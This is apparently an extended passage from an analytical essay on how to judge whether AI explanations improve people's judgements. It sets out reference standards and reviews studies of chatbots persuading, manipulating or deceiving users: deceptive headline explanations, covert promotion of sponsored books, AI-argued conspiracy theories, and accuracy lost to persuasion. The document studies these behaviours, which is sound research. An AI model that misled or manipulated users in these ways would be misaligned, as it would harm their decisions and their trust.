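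Researchers cannot observe these shares directly, because nobody can hear the same facts for the first time twice. They can, however, randomly assign people to hear the facts in different orders. If the groups reach noticeably different verdicts, order matters. If they don't, order may still have swayed individuals in opposite directions, so this test can reveal instability more easily than it can rule it out.

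### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether the clause lets the landlord raise the rent before the twelve months are over is a question of fact, or close to one. The answer doesn't depend on what the tenant would think after studying the law. The tenant's better-informed judgement is useful here because it tends to be true. A researcher who knew the right answer should use that instead, since the tenant could reflect carefully and still be wrong.

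Two tenants with the same lease and the same facts might still reasonably differ over whether the rent increase is worth a quarrel, because one values a quiet life and the other hates being pushed around. *Ideal Decisions (2005)* adapts a dilemma from Plato's *Euthyphro* to ask what the informed judgement contributes in such cases. Is something in a person's interest because their ideal self would choose it, or would their ideal self choose it because it is in the person's interest?

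David Enoch argued that idealising people's desires only makes sense on the second view, where desires track what is already good for us. In Sobel's account, Enoch compares this to maintaining a watch, which is worthwhile because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined the time, maintaining it would be pointless. Similarly, if our desires make things good for us, Enoch sees no reason to correct the desires first.

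Sobel replies with a test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester might clear the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, without assuming that any flavour is the right answer. These precautions ensure that the person reacts to the flavour itself and not to leftover toothpaste. In the same way, information about an option ensures that a desire is for the option as it really is. This seems a good reply, and it also shows that a researcher doesn't have to assume that any option is the right one. An explanation can correct the tenant's mistakes about what a dispute would involve even if no outside authority can say whether the tenant should start one.

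Better information may not settle what people would endorse. In a discussion of human oversight of AI, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that an action cannot be in line with human values if no human would endorse it "under the best case empirical conditions". They add that human input could go beyond snap preferences to include deliberation, people from varied backgrounds and incentives to reflect. One commenter replied that people reach different conclusions after fairly arbitrary changes to their reading lists or to the framing of an argument. Better conditions should remove some of this instability, but the rest can count as error only if there is an independent truth about the values in question.

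Most practical questions mix the two kinds. The tenant's choice depends on what the clause permits, how likely the landlord is to back down, and how much the tenant minds conflict. A researcher can check what the clause permits against a lawyer's reading, and can roughly check the landlord's likely response against what happened in similar disputes, but only the tenant can judge how much they mind conflict.

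### The argument for judging explanations this way

The case for the standard has four premises.

Premise 1: The purpose of showing a person an explanation with an AI's answer is to improve that person's judgement of the question.

Premise 2: A person's judgement improves when it moves closer to their better-informed judgement.

Premise 3: On many questions, people have a better-informed judgement that is stable enough to serve as a standard.

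Premise 4: Researchers can estimate that judgement without relying on the explanation they are testing.

Conclusion: Researchers should judge such explanations by whether they move people closer to their better-informed judgements.

Premise 1 is false for explanations meant for engineers and regulators, whose questions are about the model itself. It is true for explanations meant for the tenant, the patient and most other people who have a decision to make, so the conclusion applies only to explanations for people like them.

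Premise 2 faces two objections. On questions of fact, a person might move closer to the view they would hold after reflection but further from the truth, so the premise needs the qualification that the truth takes priority where it is known. On questions of value, Rosati would ask why the tenant should defer to a better-informed self with different concerns. Under the modest definition, this self is the same tenant after reading the whole lease and sleeping on it, and its role is to advise. Even an ordinary briefing can change what people care about, so some difference in concerns remains, but people willingly accept this whenever they ask a knowledgeable friend for advice.

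Order dependence counts against Premise 3. If many value questions have no stable answer, the standard cannot be used to judge explanations on the questions where people most want help. The reply is that a researcher who finds that verdicts vary with the order of the facts should report that and not score explanations as helpful or harmful on that question. How many questions have stable enough answers is an empirical matter that the philosophical literature cannot settle.

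Premise 4 is the most likely to fail as AI systems come to know more than the people they advise, and it leads to the problem of circularity discussed below.

Even if all four premises are true, someone could object that the conclusion considers only which judgements people reach, not how they reach them. An explanation might lead the tenant to the right view by citing an invented court case. But if the tenant would abandon that view on learning that the case was invented, it is not a view the tenant would endorse with better information, at least until better reasons replaced the false one. A full answer requires an account of what makes influence manipulative, which is a separate question.

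### Four hard cases

A true fact can overwhelm a person's judgement. Suppose a patient is considering an operation that kills one patient in a thousand and spares most of the others years of pain. The AI's explanation includes a truthful, detailed account of one death, and the patient refuses the operation. A definition based on better information cannot exclude this account just because it is moving, since Brandt's procedure requires vivid information and Sidgwick, in a passage that Sobel quotes, wanted the forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual".

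The problem is that the patient has a vivid impression of one outcome and only a number for the other. A fair briefing would describe the years of pain just as vividly and make clear how often each outcome occurs. The refusal would be the patient's better-informed judgement if they still refused after that briefing and again a week later, even if the surgeon found it strange, but not if it wore off along with the shock.

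Two balanced briefings can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose both contain the same arguments for and against disputing the rent increase, but one begins with the tenant's rights and the other with the value of good relations, and readers mostly side with whichever came first. If this were a question of fact, at least one group would be wrong and we could judge the briefings against the facts, but here there is no standard independent of the tenant for deciding which briefing was better.

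To find out which briefing a tenant would choose if better informed, a researcher must first decide how to inform the tenant for that choice. A tenant persuaded by the briefing on rights may well say it was the fairer of the two, and so may a tenant persuaded by the other. The researcher can give people both briefings in varied orders, allow more time, and see whether the difference between the groups' judgements shrinks. If it persists, there is no single better-informed judgement to use. Averaging the groups would hide this, since a result of 50 per cent in favour of disputing describes neither group.

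Some people would reject the truth even when informed. Suppose the tenant reads the sentence about the twelve months, hears a lawyer explain it, and still believes the landlord, a trusted family friend. On the modest definition, the tenant's better-informed judgement is false. Because the question is factual, the reference judgement should be the lawyer's, and an explanation that left the tenant's belief unchanged did not help. It may not be a bad explanation, though. If nothing could have changed this tenant's mind, the tenant would hold the same false belief in an answer-only control group, and the comparison would correctly show that the explanation made no difference.

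Treating values in the same way would be a mistake. If the tenant accepts that the rent increase is invalid but decides to pay it anyway out of loyalty, they are not denying any fact. A researcher who marked this decision as an error would be substituting their own priorities for the tenant's.

In the last case, which is the most serious for the study of AI, the only source of better information may be the AI under test. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 hard questions and gets 30 wrong. To find out what people would think if they were better informed, researchers have the same chatbot write a longer briefing on each question. Readers find the briefings convincing, even though they repeat the chatbot's mistakes. Anyone who accepted all the original explanations now appears to have judged correctly 100 times, although they were wrong 30 times. The more convincing the chatbot is, the better its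 explanations will seem. Christiano worried about this gap between approval and reflection.

Replacing people with AI predictions of their conclusions does not remove the circularity. The commenter who debated with Bridgers and colleagues suggested that an AI good at prediction could predict what a human committee would conclude, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate, and argued that checking them would need some form of human input. Faulty information could also lead the committee to the wrong verdict, so even a perfect prediction of that verdict could be wrong about the facts.

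People can avoid this circularity when they can check some of the information without trusting the AI. A chatbot that points the tenant to the second sentence of the clause has supplied the decisive information, but the tenant can read that sentence in the lease. Shemmer's point about advice applies here, since what matters is what the adviser can give the person good reason to believe. When none of the information can be checked independently, researchers can test the same kind of explanation on questions whose answers they already know, or ask experts to work through a sample without the AI's help. A second AI may also help, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

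These checks don't work for questions that no human can verify and that don't resemble any question with a known answer. For such questions, a study can show that people agree with the AI after hearing everything it has to say, but not that they would agree if they were better informed.

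## Practical substitutes for the better-informed judgement

Researchers can use several kinds of reference judgement, from an answer key to the average opinion of several hundred citizens after a long discussion. Each depends on assumptions that can fail without anyone noticing.

### Known answers

When a question has a known answer, that answer is usually the best reference judgement. Researchers count how often people answer such questions correctly, as with the examination problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment. They must assume that the answer key is correct, that the question has only one reasonable reading, and that a better-informed person would accept the answer.

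The main weakness of using questions with known answers is that they may not resemble the questions people most need help with. An explanation that helps with a physics problem may do nothing for someone choosing a career. A single outcome can also make a sound judgement look wrong. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it fails to happen. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

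Researchers can sometimes check AI advice against an outcome that nobody knew when the AI gave it. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a training method in which a model predicts whether an event will happen by a later date, using only the information available when it makes the prediction, and is rewarded according to what happens. A language model may help to interpret reports of the outcome, but it has information that the forecasting model could not have had. Researchers could test explanations in a similar way by showing people an AI forecast with or without its explanation, recording the forecasts those people then make, and comparing them with the outcome. This avoids using an AI's own judgement as the standard for assessing its advice, but it only works for questions that later events will settle.

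### Expert panels

When there is no answer key, researchers can ask experts, as they did in an experiment on screening entries to the innovation programme MIT Solve. The experts can vote or use the Delphi method, in which they answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

A panel is a good substitute if its members are usually right and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three doctors each read 80 per cent of scans correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all learned from the same mistaken textbook and misread the same scans, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time, and the doctors will agree on every wrong reading.

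Experts also have no special authority over what a person should value, so when an expert panel rates advice as good or bad, its ratings partly measure how well the advice fits the profession's own priorities.

Because experts are expensive, researchers sometimes train a model to imitate them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors grade examples of AI advice for harm, then trained a small language model to predict the grades. The model distinguished safe from harmful advice with 96 per cent accuracy, but matched the experts' exact grade on a five-point scale only 70 per cent of the time. The researchers used it to screen every message GPT-4o wrote in a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. After checking the flagged messages by hand, they judged that 0.09 per cent of all messages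 were potentially harmful.

The advice was therefore almost always safe by the experts' standard, but that does not mean it helped. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of the people who had discussed their health, careers or relationships with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted with it about hobbies.

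### The person's own verdict in hindsight

People often find out whether advice was good by living with the results. Their verdict at that point is an appealing substitute for the better-informed judgement because it is their own and draws on information they lacked before.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used this idea to train AI advisers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Liang and colleagues point out that people who rate advice immediately are rating the outcome they expect, and that the AI can influence this expectation. In simplified form, let *U*(*s*) be the value of a decision if the world turns out to be in state *s*. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability that the person gives to *s* after hearing the AI, and *P*(*s*) the probability in a model of the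 world that has no access to the conversation. Then:

Foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*)

Hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) *U*(*s*)

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying a particular model is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it does not. The real chance that it does is 20 per cent, but after a chatbot's reassurances the shopper puts it at 90 per cent. The foresight value, based on the shopper's estimate, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value, based on the real chance, is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Sounding confident can be enough to raise the foresight value, but the chatbot must lead the shopper to a better decision to raise the hindsight value.

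Liang and colleagues' method simulates the outcome of each decision and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating, called a hindsight rating. During training, language models played the shoppers and the evaluators and simulated the outcomes. The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 real people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to return the item.

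| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Nothing in the immediate ratings suggested that one chatbot was much worse than the other. However, hindsight was unusually easy in this experiment because the researchers had chosen the requirement and told buyers the one fact that mattered. The second rating was therefore close to a report of a known answer.

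Hindsight is less reliable in ordinary life, partly because of luck. A tenant who rightly disputes a rent increase and then loses the flat at the end of the lease may regret a sensible decision. People also rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, participants who bought nothing received no new information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of buying a suitable television had no reason to regret it.

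Later outcomes also take time to observe. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, argues that developers rarely measure them and rely instead on ratings from a single session. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests using actions such as returns, edits, repeated requests and cancellations. People may rate a chatbot kindly out of politeness, but they are less likely to keep a useless product for that reason. They may still keep it because returning it is a nuisance.

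### Evidence of regret

The largest body of evidence on regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 18 in every 100,000 conversations contained signs that a user had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it because it did not sound like them.

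In about another 48 of every 100,000, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs about reality, such as that there was a conspiracy against them, and some acted on those beliefs. Most of these users said they still held the beliefs, rather than expressing regret. This is a serious problem for using hindsight as a standard, because people can regret bad advice only if they discover that it was bad, and the most misleading explanations may prevent that. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

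The figure was far higher in a survey for the price-comparison company Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), in which 23 per cent of AI users in the UK said that incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. The two figures are hard to compare because the survey counted people rather than conversations and relied on their own view of whether the chatbot was to blame. Neither figure shows whether people would have regretted fewer decisions without the AI.

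### A second judgement after a debriefing

Researchers who have deliberately misled people can explain the deception and ask for a second judgement without waiting for outcomes. The second judgement can substitute for the better-informed judgement only if the debriefing supplies the relevant facts, removes the effect of the deception and puts no new pressure on people.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular readers of eBooks each chose a book from an online catalogue. A fifth of the books were randomly designated as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books. Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and chose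 again after learning which books were sponsored.

Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept their book at first. The share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. In the search group it fell by only 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

By this measure, most people stood by their choice, yet the comparison with the search group suggests that the chatbot changed what nearly four in ten people chose. Perhaps many of the books would have suited them equally well. But the second choice could not show whether someone would have preferred a different book, because the only alternative offered was a dollar.

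The debriefing may also have done more than inform people. One group had received a warning and seen "Sponsored" labels from the start, yet its share of keepers fell by 5 points. Some of these people had presumably missed the labels. Others may have been reacting against the idea of manipulation, which is how Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). In the first of four experiments, people whose AI argued for the theory raised their belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these people that the AI had misled them, and had the model rebut its own false claims in a new conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

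The final judgement was probably closer to the truth, since a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. But a second persuasive conversation can overshoot, and the drop alone does not rule this out. A later experiment in the series is more reassuring. In that experiment, the researchers also corrected the false claims of AIs that had argued against the theories. After the corrections, the belief created by arguments for a conspiracy disappeared, but the doubts created by arguments against it remained. A debriefing should produce this pattern if it separates good influence from bad.

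These second judgements came immediately after the correction. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of errors by social chatbots, warns of continued influence, in which misinformation keeps affecting people after a correction. To limit this, the researchers told participants exactly which statements were inaccurate, gave them further reading and let them ask questions.

There is also some evidence that people still judge advice differently after a debriefing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people rated an AI's advice again after a debriefing on its manipulative tactics. The control group's average accuracy rating was 3.93, compared with 3.15 among people who had used an interface that exposed such tactics. If the debriefing had supplied everything that mattered, the two ratings would probably have been much closer.

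### Statistical estimates of informed opinion

Political scientists have tried to estimate informed opinion from ordinary surveys, without informing anybody. They fit a model in which *p*(*x*, *k*) is the probability that someone with characteristics *x*, such as age, income and education, and political knowledge *k* supports a policy. Then they leave everyone's characteristics unchanged but set knowledge to its maximum, 1, and average over all *n* people in the survey:

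Informed support = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ, 1)

Suppose half of those surveyed about a cap on rents are tenants and half are homeowners. Only 10 per cent of the tenants are well informed, against 40 per cent of the owners. Among tenants, 70 per cent of the informed and 80 per cent of the rest support the cap. Among owners, the figures are 30 and 50 per cent. Overall support is about 60 per cent. If researchers polled only the informed, they would find 38 per cent support, because most informed people are owners. The statistical method restores the balance between tenants and owners and gives (70 + 30) / 2 = 50 per cent.

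Larry Bartels applied this approach to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using interviewers' ratings of how much each person knew. He estimated that incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Scott Althaus used factual quizzes to make similar estimates for opinions about policy.

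The method assumes that if uninformed people learned more, they would think like informed people with the same characteristics. But people who follow politics may differ in ways the survey did not record, such as interest in public affairs or party loyalty, and these may explain both their knowledge and their opinions. General political knowledge is also a crude stand-in for knowledge of the issue, since someone who can name every cabinet member may know nothing about rent caps. Because the estimate describes a group, it cannot show whether an explanation brought a particular tenant closer to what they would think if better informed.

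### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll informs people and measures how their opinions change. The political scientist James Fishkin first described the idea in 1988. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then repeat the survey. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's view would change if everyone had the same opportunity.

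Researchers who use this as a standard must assume that opinions changed mainly because of information, reflection and discussion, rather than social pressure or a slanted briefing. They must also assume that the opinions of another random sample would have changed similarly. The organisers' choice of experts and briefing materials can never be fully neutral, and the results go out of date as the facts change.

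### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge how AI models influence people's views. It uses the results of four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and the design of AI chatbots. The paper leaves out subjects such as immigration, where too much had changed since the last poll.

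They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them. The other quarter, a control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Discussions of the assigned topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said they had changed their views.

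Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for both the American policy questions (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect.

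The six models had very similar effects, even though participants' opinions of them differed. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and scored GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities.

Unlike the deliberative polls, conversations with AI did not reduce polarisation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but grew by a negligible 0.03 in the AI experiment. The overall spread of opinion (its standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, although this rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

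A chatbot can match the average effect of a deliberative poll without changing individual opinions in the same way. If the poll raises average support by one point, a chatbot could match it by moving everyone up one point, or by moving half of them up four points and the other half down two. Only the first looks much like the effect of a shared discussion. However, Hewitt and colleagues found that the association held within political parties and among people with similar initial attitudes, which makes the worst mismatches of this kind less likely.

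Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, caution that a model that matches the polls could still have moved people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether people come to believe true information and whether models represent different viewpoints fairly. They do not want developers to train models to match the polls, because an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They regard a zero or negative correlation as a reason to investigate.

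The researchers plan to use simulated people for routine tests of new models, and to run human experiments only when a simulation gives an unusual result. This plan depends on simulated people changing their minds as real people do. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) proposes checking this by giving people and simulated personas the same balanced information and comparing how their beliefs shift. A persona might express convincing Republican opinions at first but become more hostile to Democrats after receiving the information, whereas deliberation tends to reduce such hostility in people.

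DeliberationBench measures the effect of a whole conversation. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would also need a control group that was told the model's position on each proposal but not its reasons.

### Using one substitute to check another

Two substitutes can check each other if they are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose the statistical estimate puts informed support for the rent cap at 50 per cent, down from about 60. Unrecorded differences between people who follow politics and people who don't could have distorted this estimate. These differences matter much less in a deliberative poll, which gives a random sample of both groups the same briefing. A slanted briefing could distort the poll, but it would not affect the earlier survey. If support in the poll also falls to about 50 per cent, researchers can be more confident in both results. If it rises to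 70 per cent, they should understand why the results differ before scoring explanations against either.

Agreement between substitutes is much weaker evidence that they are right when they share a source of error, for example if the same experts wrote both the answer key and the briefing.

| Kind of question | Suitable substitute | Useful check | What a conflict might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact someone can establish now, such as what a lease permits | Known answer | Expert panel | The key is wrong or the question is ambiguous |
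| A specialist judgement with no answer key, such as whether a scan needs follow-up | Expert panel | Later outcomes | The experts share a mistake |
| A personal choice with visible results, such as a purchase | The person's verdict in hindsight | Outcomes in a control group | The person is reacting to luck or has not noticed the harm |
| A belief or choice that followed misleading advice | Second judgement after a debriefing | Known answer, or a control group that never received the advice | The debriefing left some influence in place or added its own |
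| Public opinion on an issue with good survey data | Statistical estimate | Deliberative poll | Informed people differ in unrecorded ways, or the briefing was slanted |
| A disputed policy question that mixes facts and values | Deliberative poll | Fact-check of the AI's arguments | The AI moved people in the right direction for bad reasons |

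## Persuasion and how it differs from better judgement

Persuasion is any change that a message causes in someone's belief or choice, for better or worse. If a rent increase is not due, a chatbot that talks the tenant into paying it has persuaded them, and so has one that talks them out of it. Without a reference judgement, researchers can measure persuasion but cannot check whether the change was an improvement.

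Many writers define kinds of influence partly by whether they are legitimate. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction but acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to tell from legitimate influence. A neutral definition lets researchers measure how much a message influenced people before they decide whether it did so fairly.

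### Evidence, testimony and cues

An explanation can change readers' minds by giving them evidence they can check, as when the chatbot quotes the sentence about the twelve months and the tenant finds it in the lease. It can also work as testimony, which people believe because they have grounds to trust the source. A tenant who cannot look up court decisions might accept the chatbot's account of them because its earlier accounts proved correct. An explanation may also persuade through cues such as fluency, length and a confident tone, which make it seem more believable but don't support its conclusion.

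These routes often overlap. A citation is evidence to a reader who opens it, testimony to a reader who trusts that the chatbot has read the source, and a cue to a reader who is impressed just by seeing a citation.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) describes the standard contrast in psychology between central cues, which concern the issue itself, and peripheral cues, such as the expertise of the source. This puts a source's good record in the same class as its polished style. For judging explanations it seems better to separate them, because a good record can be an excellent reason to believe someone. For example, people are right to accept a physicist's word that there are more than four phases of matter, even though most of them have never checked.

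### What counts as manipulation

An explanation that cites an invented court case seems objectionable even if it leads the tenant to the right view. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes such influence manipulative, and they disagree about how manipulation can work.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Most cues would count as manipulation under this definition, since the tenant is unlikely to notice that tidy paragraphs raised their confidence. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that people can recognise some manipulation. For example, buyers may know why an estate agent has filled a house with the smell of fresh cookies.

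On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony without conscious reasoning, so under a strict version of this account, influence through ordinary trust would count as manipulation, as would influence through cues.

Robert Noggle describes manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Any of the three routes could be used to do this. Even checkable evidence can mislead if the speaker deliberately leaves out the rest, as a dishonest landlord might by quoting only the sentence about notice. But a chatbot that left out the same evidence by mistake would not be tricking anyone, and it is unclear whether chatbots have the intentions that trickery requires.

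The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) also discusses pressure, such as nagging and guilt trips, which can be open and involve no false belief. A chatbot would apply pressure by telling the tenant that only a selfish person would make trouble for a landlord.

Klenk himself equates manipulation with indifference, and counts influence as manipulative if the person exerting it aims at an effect and does not choose the method in order to show people their reasons.

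| Account of manipulation | Checkable evidence | Trusted testimony | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Usually acceptable | Acceptable if the source is open | Usually manipulative |
| Bypassing reason | Acceptable | Manipulative on a strict reading | Manipulative |
| Trickery | Manipulative if meant to mislead | Manipulative if meant to mislead | Manipulative if meant to mislead |
| Pressure | Acceptable | Acceptable unless refusal carries a cost | Acceptable unless refusal carries a cost |
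| Indifference | Manipulative if chosen only because it works | Manipulative if chosen only because it works | Manipulative if chosen only because it works |

The indifference account of manipulation probably suits AI best, because it doesn't require an intention to deceive and could cover a system that learned its style from being trained for approval. Oddly, it also implies that a system that quoted the decisive sentence of the lease only because quotations persuade tenants would be manipulating the tenant while informing them. So whether an explanation manipulates people is a separate question from whether it improves their judgement.

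### Would a wrong answer have looked as convincing?

If an AI would have given an equally convincing explanation for a wrong answer, then a convincing explanation gives the reader no reason to believe the answer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose a chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time on questions of a certain kind. Its explanations convince a particular reader in 80 per cent of the cases where it is right and 60 per cent of those where it is wrong. Then:

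P(right | convincing) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.74 ≈ 0.76

Out of 100 answers, the reader finds 74 convincing, of which 56 are right. A convincing explanation therefore justifies raising confidence from 70 per cent to about 76. If the explanations convince the reader in 80 per cent of cases whether the answer is right or wrong, the probability that a convincing answer is right is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70, and the reader should not change their confidence.

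| Convinces when right | Convinces when wrong | Justified confidence if convinced | Justified confidence if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 76% | 54% |
| 80% | 20% | 90% | 37% |

Anyone who feels 90 per cent sure after a convincing explanation is in effect assuming that explanations for wrong answers would convince them only about one time in five. If a convincing explanation is evidence for an answer, an unconvincing one must be evidence against it, so a reader whose confidence rises after every explanation is making a mistake.

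The chatbot's original explanation of the lease fails this test because it would have read the same whether or not the lease contained the second sentence. The second sentence itself passes because the tenant could find it only if it was in the lease. The chatbot's testimony affects the calculation mostly through the 70 per cent figure, which is the chatbot's track record.

Relying on cues can also improve judgement. Klenk notes that using a mental shortcut is rational when it correlates with what one wants to know. If a chatbot hesitated mainly when it was wrong, its hesitant tone would be a useful warning. Fluency may once have been a modest sign that a writer knew the subject, but it is a very weak sign in text from a language model.

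A single reader cannot observe these rates, but researchers can estimate something close to them from how often people accept right and wrong answers. The tenant could get a rough idea by asking the chatbot to argue the opposite case and seeing whether that argument sounds as convincing.

The test does not cover everything that matters about influence. A chatbot that frightened tenants into agreement, but only when it was right, would pass, even though there would still be something wrong with frightening them.

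### Methods that raise persuasion and lower accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, measured participants' agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

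The researchers compared eight sets of instructions for the model. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, the most of any. Two techniques from psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

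The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted much of its persuasive effect. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that increased persuasion tended to make the claims less accurate.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | Increased | 62% of claims accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
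| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasiveness (open models) | Up 2.3 points | Share of accurate claims down 2.2 points |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | Up 3.5 points | Share of accurate claims down 12.5 points |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | No significant change | Share of accurate claims up 4.9 points |

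Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings produced an effect of 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of claims inaccurate. The average across the study was 16 per cent of claims inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible.

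Hackenburg and colleagues had no reference judgement for the political questions, so they could not show that people's opinions got worse. But they had assigned the positions, so a model arguing for a position was no evidence that it was right. Only the model's specific claims could give people a good reason to change their minds, and people had little time to check them. The models were also well behind today's, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

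### Explanations for false answers

Unlike most political opinions, news headlines can be scored as true or false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group, the answer-only control, saw only the label, while the other also read an explanation by GPT-3. For a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the deceptive explanation described a bus tour with stops in several cities.

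Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. This is fairly direct evidence that an explanation can make a wrong answer more misleading. People who scored well on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not clearly less misled.

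The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones, is less secure. Danry and colleagues measured how far ratings moved in either direction, and did not plan this comparison in advance. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If most people's initial ratings leaned towards the correct answer, deceptive explanations could change ratings by more than honest ones could.

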